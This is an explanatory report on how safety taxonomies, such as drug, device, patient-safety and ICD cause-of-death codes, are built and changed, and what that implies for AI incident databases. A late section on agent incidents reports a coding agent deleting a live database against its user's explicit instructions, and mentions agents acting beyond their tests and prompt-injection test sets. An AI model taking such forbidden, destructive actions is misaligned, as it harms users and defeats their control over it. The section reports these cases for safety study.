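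Clinicians also have more choices, because they can select a ready-made concept or combine simpler ones, such as a type of injury and a part of the body. Two doctors may therefore record the same injury differently. If the ready-made concept has a complete definition, software can detect that the two records are equivalent. But it can't detect that a doctor has chosen the wrong diagnosis, so formal logic doesn't remove the coder disagreements that affect AI databases.

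Health services also need to translate these detailed records into ICD, which they use for statistics. ICD puts each condition in one category so that the totals add up, while a SNOMED CT concept can belong to several groups. Translation therefore sometimes needs rules as well as pairs of matching terms. In ICD-10, for example, software needs the patient's age to code bronchitis that a doctor hasn't described as acute or chronic, because it counts as acute in children under 15 but has its own category in older patients.

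Translation in the other direction is harder, because many SNOMED CT concepts can map to one ICD category. Once a record contains only the ICD code, nobody can recover the detail from it.

SNOMED CT also has a mapping to MedDRA, which could help a hospital turn a diagnosis in a patient's record into a term for a side-effect report. SNOMED International's *2026 SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package PRODUCTION release available* (2026) announced the latest version. Unlike the old codes in MedDRA's first release, this mapping connects two vocabularies that both keep changing, so somebody has to keep it up to date.

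### WHO's classification became a framework

General patient safety covers more kinds of events than drug or device safety does, including falls, infections, missed diagnoses and operations on the wrong part of the body. WHO commissioned an international classification of these incidents soon after it published draft reporting guidelines in 2005. Experts in medicine, law, safety and engineering worked on it for years but didn't complete it, and in 2009 they produced a framework instead. WHO's *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009) states that the framework "is not a classification". The framework has ten broad classes, including incident type, patient outcomes, contributing factors and actions to reduce risk.

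WHO's classification provides some useful distinctions. It uses "near miss" more narrowly than most AI databases do, for an incident that didn't reach the patient. If a nurse connects the wrong bag of blood but notices before the transfusion starts, that is a near miss. It becomes a "no harm incident" if the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, because every safeguard failed and the patient was lucky. An AI database that puts both under "near harm" would lose this distinction.

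According to WHO's later guidance, *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020), few organisations adopted the framework because many reporting systems already existed, it had wider purposes than incident reporting, and few people knew about it. The framework had more influence on ICD-11, the latest version of the disease classification, which uses a related model to record patient safety events.

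WHO then tried a much smaller model. The *Minimal Information Model User Guide* describes a simple tool for collecting the minimum information needed to learn from an incident. The basic version has eight categories: the patient, the time, the place, the agents involved, the type of incident, its outcome, the resulting action and the reporter's role. The advanced version has ten, because it replaces the agents involved with separate categories for causes, contributing factors and mitigating factors. Both versions also include a written account.

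In a 2015 pilot, WHO and the EU compared the model with 407 incident reports, in 25 different formats, from ten European countries. Seven of the countries already collected information in every category. This is an encouraging but modest result for anyone who wants a minimal schema for AI incidents. An earlier WHO evaluation had found that broad categories were fairly consistent between countries but the detailed content varied greatly, and WHO says the categories for causes still need work.

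Only four countries joined a later pilot in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. All four complied with the basic model, but the survey found that resistance to change was the greatest obstacle to using it.

### The US Common Formats and a nearly empty national database

The United States went further and built a national database. A 2005 law created a system of patient safety organisations, which confidentially collect and analyse incident reports from hospitals. The law protects this material from most use in court. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) oversees the programme and publishes the Common Formats, which are standard definitions and forms.

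The formats combine general forms, which apply to any safety concern, with forms for particular kinds of event, such as falls. A 2013 document from the US health department, HHS, says they also specify the permitted values for each field and when a coder has to fill it in. Reports reach the national database in four steps, according to AHRQ's *How Does the NPSD Work?*:

1. A hospital reports an incident, near miss or unsafe condition to its patient safety organisation.
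2. The organisation puts the report into the Common Formats and sends it to a privacy centre.
3. The privacy centre removes identifying details.
4. The national database combines the report with others for analysis.

Participation is voluntary at almost every stage, so hospitals don't have to join, and patient safety organisations don't have to use the Common Formats or send reports on. AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard* shows 3,766,017 events between 2010 and 2025, but AHRQ warns that they aren't a representative sample and can't show how common any problem is.

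Few organisations also contribute to the total. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general, examined 44 patient safety organisations that work with hospitals. Of these, 23 used some version of the Common Formats in 2023. Only three had sent data to the national database in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 a year.

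Even organisations that use the Common Formats may not have comparable data. The inspector general interviewed five organisations, of which four had modified the formats and one didn't use them. Some also disagreed about what counts as preventable harm. The sample is small, but it shows how organisations can end up using different versions of a common standard when nobody has to follow it.

Patient safety organisations also see little benefit in contributing. Converting their records takes work, and experts told the inspector general that the national analysis is too general to help hospitals much. A better file format would not remove hospitals' fears that the health department might punish them for what they report, or that courts won't uphold the law's confidentiality protections.

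The inspector general suggests that AI could convert records automatically. Alternatively, each organisation could keep its records and run the same query on them, sharing only the results. That could reduce the cost and ease privacy worries. But the combined results would still be misleading if each organisation defined harm differently, and the inspector general separately recommends aligning those definitions.

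AHRQ agreed, but had not finished its work on alignment as of 2026, according to the HHS OIG web page that tracks the recommendations. The agency may struggle to finish. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, reported in July that it had 74 employees left, down from about 300 in early 2025. A shared classification is vulnerable if it depends on one agency's budget.

### Why did drug terms spread when patient safety terms did not?

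Regulation is probably the main reason. A company that wants to sell a drug has to send safety data to regulators, who can require a particular format. Hospitals could treat patients without using the Common Formats. The device terminology has also spread furthest where regulators use or require it.

Drug companies also had a reason to want a common standard, because multinationals had to code their data in different vocabularies for different regulators and could expect to save money with a single list. By contrast, a hospital that adopts the Common Formats has to do extra work, and most of the benefit goes to other hospitals.

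The tasks also differ. MedDRA mostly describes what happened to a patient's body, such as nausea, which regulators on every continent can recognise. Patient safety organisations also want to know why an event happened, which depends on staffing, equipment and how a particular ward works. WHO found it easier to get agreement on broad categories than on causes, and organisations that run AI databases will probably find the same.

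Another obstacle is that organisations collect data for different purposes. The inspector general gives the example of falls in hospital. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, collects data on falls to adjust what it pays hospitals. A patient safety organisation needs different data to prevent falls, so hospitals have to record the same event in two ways. A common list of terms can't fully solve this, because the two bodies need to know different things about each fall.

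Legally requiring a classification doesn't guarantee good information either. Companies can only code the side effects they hear about, and many patients never report theirs. MedDRA established a common language for describing reports, but it didn't establish how often drugs cause harm.

### England replaces its national reporting system

England already had the kind of national database American reformers wanted, the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), which held reports from hospitals across the country. The system was ageing, and the health service replaced it with Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), which began in July 2021. The NRLS closed at the end of June 2024.

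The new service records more than the old one did. Staff can enter risks and examples of good care as well as incidents, list several patients under one incident, and grade psychological harm separately from physical harm. Hospitals had to extract records and upload them to the old system, but the new one receives them immediately. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* found that the typical delay between an incident and its appearance in the national data had been 18 to 32 days for most of that period, but fell to zero in the new system.

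The levels used to grade physical harm stayed the same, although NHS England clarified some of the definitions. The figures still changed sharply. This table compares monthly averages from the period when most reports went to the old system with those from the first six months after it closed.

| Physical harm | Old system, incidents a month | New system, incidents a month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
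| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

NHS England thinks a real increase in fatal incidents is unlikely, although the table, taken literally, would mean that they more than doubled. It points out that the old procedure allowed the level of harm to be checked before the data became available, and that staff may have made more mistakes in an unfamiliar system. Staff may also have recorded fewer minor incidents, and a different mix of organisations was reporting. Clearer definitions could have moved cases between low, moderate and severe harm, but are less likely to explain the rise in deaths. The report doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed.

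Pharmacies had reported 92,865 incidents to the old system since January 2021 but only 15,739 to the new one by the end of 2024, partly because most of them switched late. Their contracts require them to connect to the new service, but only 3,930 of England's 10,434 pharmacies had an account by then. Recording most incidents remains voluntary, even for pharmacies with an account.

This assessment comes from the organisation that runs the service. Some staff raised concerns about how NHS England developed and introduced the system, and the charity Patient Safety Learning wrote to NHS England about them. The replacement is also incomplete. NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems* says that a separate database for serious incidents will keep running until a later version of the new service can replace it.

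Most organisations seem to have kept sending reports to the old system after they joined the new one. If they entered some incidents in both, comparing the levels of harm that staff assigned to the same event could have helped to explain the jump in harm. But the two databases had no common identifier, so NHS England can't readily tell which records describe the same incident.

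## What does it cost to change a taxonomy?

When the United States changed its list of causes of death in 1999, its statisticians planned for the problem that NHS England later faced. They took deaths already coded with the old list and coded them again with the new one, so any difference between the two sets of totals could only come from the change of list.

### Four kinds of taxonomy drift

Taxonomy drift is a change in a taxonomy's categories, or in how coders apply them, that makes earlier and later records less comparable. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes changes that came with American statisticians' move from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10). These changes illustrate four kinds of drift.

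| Kind of drift | Example | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| New category | ICD-10 added a code for alcoholic liver failure | Deaths moved there from alcohol dependence and chronic hepatitis |
| Split or merged category | One code for heart attacks became six, and three codes for high blood pressure became one | Analysts can add the six new codes together but can't divide the old total into six |
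| New definition | ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, while ICD-10 accepts any mention of it | Recorded Alzheimer's deaths rose sharply |
| Same category, applied differently | Under ICD-10, coders more often treat pneumonia as the result of another illness and record that illness instead | Recorded pneumonia deaths fell sharply |

A change in how coders apply a category is the hardest to notice, because the category's name and description can stay the same. Renaming a category may matter much less. When ICD-10 renamed "suicide" as "intentional self-harm", the number of deaths in the category hardly changed.

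AI databases can drift in this way too. The second version of the AI Incident Database's editors' guide keeps the distinctions between incidents, issues and variants but adds practices that editors have developed since the first. If editors now decide borderline cases differently, the number of recorded incidents will change even though the definition of an incident has not.

### Why a growing "other" category is a warning

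Most taxonomies have an "other" category for events that fit nowhere else. If a growing share of events falls into it, the remaining categories may no longer describe what is happening. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other", so a researcher could see that incidents were increasing but not which technology was involved.

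The "other" category can also grow because of a new coding rule. When a death certificate mentioned a fracture but gave no cause for it, ICD-9 coders assumed a fall. ICD-10 coders put the death under "exposure to unspecified factor", and recorded deaths from falls dropped by about 16%. Database maintainers therefore need to read a sample of the "other" records before adding a category, to find out whether the events have changed or only the rules.

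### Coding the same deaths twice

The United States used ICD-9 for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and ICD-10 from 1999. The number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000, and some rules for choosing the underlying cause of death also changed. Anderson and colleagues measured the combined effect as follows:

1. They took death certificates from 1996, which already had an ICD-9 cause.
2. They ran the certificates through software that applied the ICD-10 rules. It rejected about 20% of them, and staff coded some of these by hand.
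3. This gave them 1,852,671 deaths with both codes, or 80% of the year's total.
4. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9.

The result is the comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to a cause under the new version ÷ deaths assigned to it under the old version

Coding the same death certificates gave 17,791 deaths from septicaemia (blood poisoning) under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, an increase of about 19%.

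Deaths can move into and out of a category even when its ratio is about 1. The ratio for cancer was 1.007, but many deaths had moved into the category from pneumonia and others out of it to HIV. Analysts can use the ratio to correct a total, but not to re-code a particular record.

The 2001 ratios were preliminary. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, gives the final ratios on its *Comparability ratio* page, which it updated in September 2026.

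| Cause of death | Final ratio | Change in deaths due to the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5812 | 58% more |
| Kidney disease (nephritis, nephrotic syndrome and nephrosis) | 1.2555 | 26% more |
| Suicide | 1.0022 | Almost none |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6974 | 30% fewer |

### One trend with and without the correction

The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and, in preliminary figures, 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%.

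To compare the two years fairly, an analyst multiplies the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio. This gives 91,871 × 0.6974 ≈ 64,071, an estimate of how many deaths ICD-10 would have assigned to the category in 1998. The fall from 64,071 to 63,686 is 0.6%, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from the new rules.

The figures for Alzheimer's disease are harder to correct. Recorded deaths rose from 22,725 in 1998 to 44,507 in 1999, an increase of 96%, and the disease went from the 12th leading cause of death to the 8th. CDC attributed this at the time mainly to the category's new inclusion of "presenile dementia", which ICD-9 had counted separately. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 1.5812 reduces the increase to 24%.

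Even 24% is probably too high, because the ratio comes from deaths in 1996. From 1996 to 1998, deaths classed under ICD-9 as presenile dementia rose much faster than those classed as Alzheimer's. Anderson and colleagues estimate that a ratio based on 1998 deaths would be at least 1.69, which would reduce the increase to about 16% or less. A comparability ratio can therefore go out of date within two years, and AI incidents change much faster than causes of death.

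CDC also warns that the ratios may not suit figures for a particular age group, race or sex. Similarly, a ratio calculated from all AI incidents might be wrong for incidents involving driverless cars or incidents in one country.

Ratios can also include mistakes. Part of the fall in recorded deaths from viral hepatitis came from errors in the coding software, which put some of them in the wrong category. Deaths from motor vehicle accidents at first appeared to fall by 15%, because ICD-10 required the certificate to state that a motor vehicle was involved. US officials then decided that an accident on a road or highway would be enough, and the final ratio was 0.95.

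### False breaks in hospital data

In October 2015, American hospitals and doctors switched to a more detailed version of ICD-10 for diagnoses. The number of codes in use rose from 14,567 to 71,486. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) looked for sudden changes in the insurance claims of more than 18 million people. They used three existing systems that group the codes into broader categories, because there were too many codes to analyse separately.

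None of the 19 categories in the broadest system jumped or fell by 20% or more at the switch. In each of the two finer systems, which had 127 and 282 categories, about 16% of the categories did.

Recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% in a classification system that the US government uses to distribute money among competing health plans, but hardly changed in the other fine-grained system, which was applied to the same claims. The government's system had started to include one type of heart attack in 2015, whereas the other had included it all along. This change in the mapping from codes to categories produced the apparent increase.

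Slavova, Costich and colleagues (2018), in *Interrupted time series design*, found a false break in Kentucky's hospital records caused by a coding guideline. When hospitals switched to a new version of the coding system, the share of injuries with "undetermined" intent fell by 3.4 percentage points, and the share classed as unintentional rose by almost exactly as much. Under the new guidelines, coders were to treat an injury as accidental if nobody had stated the intent. Injuries from overexertion also seemed to drop for a year, because the new version had no code for them until October 2016.

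The guideline's mistake would be easy to repeat in AI databases. MIT's causal taxonomy classifies incidents by whether the outcome was intentional, which is often unclear from news reports. If a database's coders had to choose "unintentional" whenever a report left this unclear, deliberate misuse of AI would appear to decline.

### What the switch cost in money and staff time

Anderson and colleagues say preparing US death statistics for ICD-10 took a team of epidemiologists, statisticians, programmers, coding specialists and systems analysts more than seven years. The team had to revise software, training materials, publications and checking procedures. Anderson and colleagues call this an enormous national investment but give no dollar figure.

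Double coding added to the work. The software rejected more than 450,000 of the 1996 certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand in time for the preliminary results. They couldn't re-code some of the others because the original input files were lost, according to CDC's documentation.

Slavova and colleagues cite earlier research in which hospital coders took significantly longer per record under the new version. In Kentucky, the share of injury records that gave a cause fell from 91.7% in September 2015 to 83.7% in October, then recovered to 91.6% in November. Hospitals don't need cause codes to get paid, so coders under pressure could leave them out. People filing AI incident reports would probably also skip optional fields when a taxonomy changes.

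AIID is much smaller, with fewer than 2,000 incidents, so a small team could code every one under two versions of a taxonomy. The main expense would be paying people who can read long and sometimes contradictory news reports.

### What happened to old AI records

AI taxonomies have changed several times already, and only one of the three changes below seems to have included re-coding the old records.

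| Change | Did anyone re-code the old records? |
|---|---|
| CSET's first taxonomy to its second, in AIID | Unclear, but AIID keeps the two sets of labels separate |
| MIT tracker's 10 types of harm to 13 | Apparently yes, for all of AIID's incidents |
| MIT's 23 subcategories of mitigation to 32, in a study by another team | The study reports none; the team labelled a different set of records |

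The labels from CSET's first taxonomy cover about 100 incidents, according to AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. They include an overall severity rating, from negligible to critical, and a field for whether the event caused harm or was a near miss. CSET later labelled nearly 300 incidents with its second taxonomy, CSETv1, but the public description of CSETv1 doesn't say whether these include the original 100. Severity is also difficult to track between the two taxonomies, because CSET left severity for future versions of the framework behind CSETv1.

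The AI Incident Database (AIID) labels CSETv0 and CSETv1 separately, which helps stop researchers from mixing them by accident. But its page for CSETv0 describes that taxonomy as the "second edition", and the same description appears in its *CSETv1 Charts*, so even a careful reader could cite the wrong version.

The MIT tracker handled its old records better. It used to rate each incident for 10 types of harm and now rates 13. MIT AI Risk Repository says the language-model pipeline has classified all of AIID's incidents on the new scale. A chart of psychological harm, one of the three added types, can therefore include incidents from before the change. Another page of the tracker's documentation still referred to 10 types after the scale had grown.

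CSET's first taxonomy included psychological harm, with 18 incidents. The category was not among the ten types that MIT based on CSET's later work, but MIT then added it. A researcher who relied on the category names alone might conclude that chatbots had introduced a new kind of harm.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it developed the classifier in stages and used spot checks to correct mistakes. Labels from different stages are comparable only if the team re-ran it on the whole database after each change. In June 2026, MIT measured agreement among reviewers who had rated ten types of harm, so that test probably doesn't show how reliably anyone can apply the three new types.

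The largest expansion comes from outside MIT. MIT had built a taxonomy of mitigations, which are actions people take to reduce harm, from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and used GPT-5-mini to extract what organisations had actually done. They found mitigations in 6,893 of the articles.

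Many of the mitigations described in the articles didn't fit MIT's 23 subcategories, so the team added nine, covering responses such as product withdrawals, court action, compensation and denials of responsibility. GPT-5-mini then assigned up to five subcategories to each article's mitigations, producing 23,994 labels. Of these, 9,629 (40%) were in the new subcategories.

The paper describes this as a 67% increase in coverage, which is the 9,629 labels in the new subcategories divided by the 14,365 in the old ones. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32. Neither percentage shows how many responses the old taxonomy would have missed, because the model might have placed some of the 9,629 in an old subcategory if it had no alternative. Popchanovska and colleagues could find out by relabelling the same articles with only the original 23 subcategories, as the American statisticians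 did with death certificates.

Some of the growth also reflects a change in what is being classified. MIT's taxonomy covers measures that experts recommend, whereas the new study covers whatever organisations did after something went wrong. Few safety frameworks would recommend denying responsibility, and it is debatable whether a denial counts as mitigation. Still, a taxonomy without categories for lawsuits or product withdrawals leaves out much of what happens after an AI incident.

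### Version numbers, identifiers and redirects

The remedy that takes the least work is to put a version number on every label. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's bad advice has the label "false medical information, version 1". If version 2 moves wrong doses into a category of their own, a researcher can see why the older incident isn't in that category. Maintainers also need to write and publish a list of what changed in each version. Under its May 2025 policy for new taxonomies, the AI Incident Database prefers organisations that will maintain their categories and keep applying them to new incidents, but it doesn't ask for version numbers.

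A persistent identifier is a code that always points to the same category, even if someone renames the category. Software can then recognise that "suicide" and "intentional self-harm" are the same category. Maintainers have to create a new identifier whenever they change a definition substantially, even when keeping the old one would be more convenient. Otherwise the code would stay the same while its meaning changed, as happened with the name "pneumonia".

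Redirects send anyone who looks up a retired category to its replacement. They work well when two categories merge, since every old record belongs in the combined one, but they fail when a category splits. If "false medical information" becomes "wrong dose" and "wrong diagnosis", old records can't be sorted by an automatic rule, so somebody has to reread them. Ellis and colleagues report that only 5% of the old American diagnosis codes could be matched one-to-one with a new code.

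### Double coding and re-coding

Coding a sample of incidents under both versions of a taxonomy gives a comparability ratio for each category, which is the number of incidents under the new version divided by the number under the old. In a small database, the ratio is unreliable for rare categories. If 12 incidents in a sample belong to a category under the old version and nine under the new one, the ratio is 0.75. If coders had put two more incidents in the category under the new version, it would have been 0.92.

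The comparison also has to separate the effects of changing the taxonomy from ordinary disagreement between coders. Some of the sample should therefore go to a second coder who uses the old version. The AI Incident Database already has material for such a check, including a separate page for the labels of one of CSET's two annotators.

Re-coding every old record avoids the need for a ratio. Human coders are slow at this, but a language model could probably relabel all of AIID in a day or less. The database would have to keep the original reports, because the title and a short summary might not contain the facts that a new category requires. A model can't re-code a lost article, just as CDC couldn't re-code a lost file.

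Changing the model can itself cause a break in the time series. Suppose an old model finds over-reliance on AI in 8% of incidents, and a more sensitive one would find it in 12% of the same incidents. If the database uses the new model only for records from January onwards, over-reliance will seem to rise by half in January, even though neither the taxonomy nor the incidents have changed.

Popchanovska and colleagues found that the share of labels in each category varied by only 1–3% when they changed the instructions to GPT-5-mini. This is somewhat reassuring, but they didn't compare different models. Individual incidents may also have changed labels, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals, as with the ratio for cancer deaths.

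The safest approach is to run a new model on the whole database and record the model, prompt and taxonomy version with each label. Maintainers should also test each model on the same set of human-coded incidents. They need to keep the old labels too, because they may be unable to reproduce them if a company withdraws the old model. McGregor wrote in 2021 that AIID offered weekly snapshots of the complete database, which would let researchers check figures published before the labels changed.

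### Stability or new categories?

A taxonomy that never changes can also give misleading figures. ICD-9 put deaths from "Alzheimer's dementia" under presenile dementia, so its totals for Alzheimer's disease were consistent from year to year but far too low. The break in 1999 made trends harder to chart, but it gave a much better estimate of how many people the disease was killing.

AI agents create a similar problem. A coder could have labelled the Hugging Face break-in a security breach and the visa applications a technical failure. Both labels are defensible, but a researcher who searched for either one would miss that, in both cases, agents took actions outside their tests that nobody had intended.

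Agents are spreading too quickly to wait several years for a new edition, but revising the whole taxonomy after every surprising incident would make trends impossible to follow. It is better to keep a few broad categories fixed for long periods and change the detailed ones more often. The American insurance claims support this, since the large breaks appeared only in the finer groupings. However, a new type of failure can grow inside a broad category for years without changing its total very much.

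A database could therefore add "unintended action by an agent" as an extra tag straight away, without moving any incident out of its present category. This would leave existing trends intact and give coders time to test the definition. If it works, the tag can become a full category in the next version. Someone would still have to search the older records for cases that fit, or a chart of agent failures would begin in the month the database added the tag.

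## What safety learning is lost when categories do not match?

Suppose three pharmacy chains license the same chatbot, and over one winter it tells a customer of each chain to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. Three databases record one case each, under "false medical information", "injury from a consumer service" and "over-reliance on AI". The staff of each database see only one odd event, so nobody realises the product is faulty, and a fourth chain starts using it in spring.

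### Five lessons that can go missing

| What goes wrong | In the pharmacy example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated failure looks like several unrelated ones | The three cases have three different labels | A common category for how the system failed |
| A weak signal stays too small to notice | Staff investigate a product after three similar reports, and no database has three | Pooling the records under one label |
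| Double counting creates a false trend | Two databases record the same lawsuit, and a merged chart shows harm rising | A shared incident number |
| Nobody connects a warning to the harm that follows | A researcher had reported the fault a year earlier, as a hazard | A link between the hazard and the incidents |
| A fix doesn't reach other users | One chain adds a dose check, and the others never hear of it | A field for fixes, and someone whose job is to pass them on |

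Mismatched categories are the main reason that repeat incidents go unrecognised and that reports of the same problem are split across categories. Double counting has more to do with identifiers. A fix may fail to spread even when every label matches, because someone still has to send it to the people who need it.

Linking records can also add information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites research on aircraft that hit birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US database, and they added details to another 7% that others had already reported. Without a way to match the duplicates, those details would have been in separate records.

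### How two labels can hide a signal

Drug regulators look for unexpected side effects with measures such as the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs:

PRR = (reports of the reaction with this drug ÷ all reports for this drug) ÷ (reports of the reaction with other drugs ÷ all reports for other drugs)

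A PRR of 1 means the reaction is no more prominent for this drug than for others. One common rule flags a drug for review if there are at least three reports of the reaction, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the number of reports departs from the number expected if the drug were like any other.

Suppose a database has 200 reports about a new drug, four of which describe liver damage, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, 500 of which describe liver damage. Now suppose coders have two labels for liver damage, "hepatitis" and "liver injury", and use each for half of the cases.

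| | One label | Each of two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for the new drug | 4 of 200 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Reports for other drugs | 500 of 100,000 (0.5%) | 250 of 100,000 (0.25%) |
| PRR | 4 | 4 |
| Chi-squared, with the usual correction for small numbers | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Does the rule flag the drug? | Yes | No |

The PRR is the same in both columns because the split halved the figures for every drug. But with only two reports under each label, an analyst can't rule out coincidence. One more report under either label would be enough to flag the drug, but only after a fifth patient has been harmed.

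Analysts could use AI databases to calculate the same ratio for products. They could check, for example, whether self-harm makes up a larger share of the incidents involving one company's chatbot than of those involving its rivals' chatbots. The method is attractive for AI because it compares reports with other reports, so nobody needs to know how many people use each product. A serious weakness is that the ratio would rise if journalists took a special interest in one company's chatbot and self-harm, even if the chatbot were no worse than others. Even for drugs, a high ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a cause.

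### Broad groups can hide a signal too

Merging labels too broadly can also hide a safety problem. Suppose the analyst puts the four liver reports into a broad class of "digestive disorders", along with nausea and stomach ache. The class accounts for 44 of the new drug's 200 reports (22%) and 20,000 of the 100,000 reports for other drugs (20%). The PRR is now 1.1, so it no longer reveals the liver damage.

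*A case report*, a paper on grouping terms for drug reactions, explains that coders need many precise terms to record what happened, but that having many terms with few connections between them leaves the data too sparse for statistical analysis. According to *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*, analysts often have to group similar MedDRA terms, such as infectious hepatitis and viral hepatitis, to detect a signal.

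MedDRA's own groups can mix relevant terms with irrelevant ones. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* notes that the group for coronary artery disorders includes heart attacks but also "chest discomfort", which can have many other causes. For abdominal pain, FDA staff needed terms from at least two MedDRA groups, which also contained bad breath and hiccups, according to *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*.

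A group of terms that works well for one purpose can work poorly for another. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* proposes groups of near-synonyms to make drug labels easier to read, but warns against using them to detect signals. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* points out that analysts also have to choose their terms before they run the detection software. Otherwise they could keep regrouping the reports until something crossed the threshold.

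So if AI databases shared only a few broad categories, researchers could pool the records and still miss the pharmacy chatbot, because three overdoses would be hard to spot in a "misinformation" category full of faked videos of politicians. The databases would also need to keep their detailed labels so that researchers could regroup the records for each new question.

### Recording how AI agents fail

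Different labels can hide what AI agent failures have in common, as with the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, argue that databases should therefore record the mechanism of each failure. Their registry contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has fields for how independently the agent was acting, what set off the event, which safeguards were in place and whether anyone was harmed. Coders enter "unknown" for anything missing from the source.

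In one record, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. This is one of 92 cases in the registry that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm.

Kumar and colleagues compared these records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that an agent reads. A developer who used only InjecAgent would never test for failures without an attacker, such as the one at Replit. Identifying this gap depends on a field that records whether there was an attacker.

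The registry also provides a rare measure of double counting. The team searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidate records, of which 115 were duplicates. Counting every record without removing duplicates would have overstated the total by 24%.

Mixing field events with research findings can be just as misleading. Among generative AI systems that took some action themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for simple assistants. These records can't show whether autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, usually before anyone was hurt. In a separate check on the full registry, Kumar and colleagues adjusted each group to have the same mix of field events and research findings. The shares involving real harm then ranged from 34% to 45%, with simple assistants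 at 42% and fully autonomous agents at 45%.

A mandatory field is only useful if somebody knows what to put in it. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't include whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. The trigger is "other" in 113 records. The second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so there is no measure of how often independent coders would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see the problem. They make a good case for recording mechanisms, but they don't test whether the fields help anyone recognise a repeated failure sooner.

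### Warnings from developers and harms in the news

Developers often know a model's weaknesses before the public does, and many publish them in a "model card", a document that describes the model. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined whether these warnings resemble the harms that later occur. Of the 461,181 model cards they collected from Hugging Face, only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content. Most of these empty sections still contained the blank template.

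The team used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest and sort them into the MIT AI Risk Repository's seven domains. They sorted 869 AIID incidents in the same way and used MIT's own labels for risks that researchers had identified. The table shows four of the domains.

| Domain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
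| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limitations. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers have a blind spot for malicious use, including fraud. That may be right, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Most of the cards with risk sections were copies of other cards, so a few widely copied warnings strongly affect the developers' column. The incidents come from the news, which covers some kinds of incident more than others. Someone who publishes a small model for sorting emails also has no particular reason to warn about deepfakes.

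The comparison was possible only because the team put all three sources into the same categories. They also tried an older taxonomy from Google DeepMind, which has no category for technical failures. The language model put many of those failures under "representation and toxicity", which made up more than 62% of the unique risks in the catalogue. The nearest equivalent in MIT's taxonomy made up 44%. A reader who saw one chart from each taxonomy could easily think that developers had become much more worried about bias.

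Even a shared category might not connect a warning to a later harm. One model card warns that a video model "outputs realistic faces". AIID records an incident in which fraudsters used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The warning is relevant, but so vague that it would fit hundreds of other incidents equally well. Rao and colleagues recommend that every risk description at least include the situation in which harm could occur. This would require changing the schema, because classifying a warning can't supply a detail that the developer left out.

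### Can the FDA's codes describe an AI failure?

Medical device reports are a better test than news stories because US law requires manufacturers to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 involving AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their manufacturers may simply have been more careful about reporting, so these were not necessarily the worst devices.

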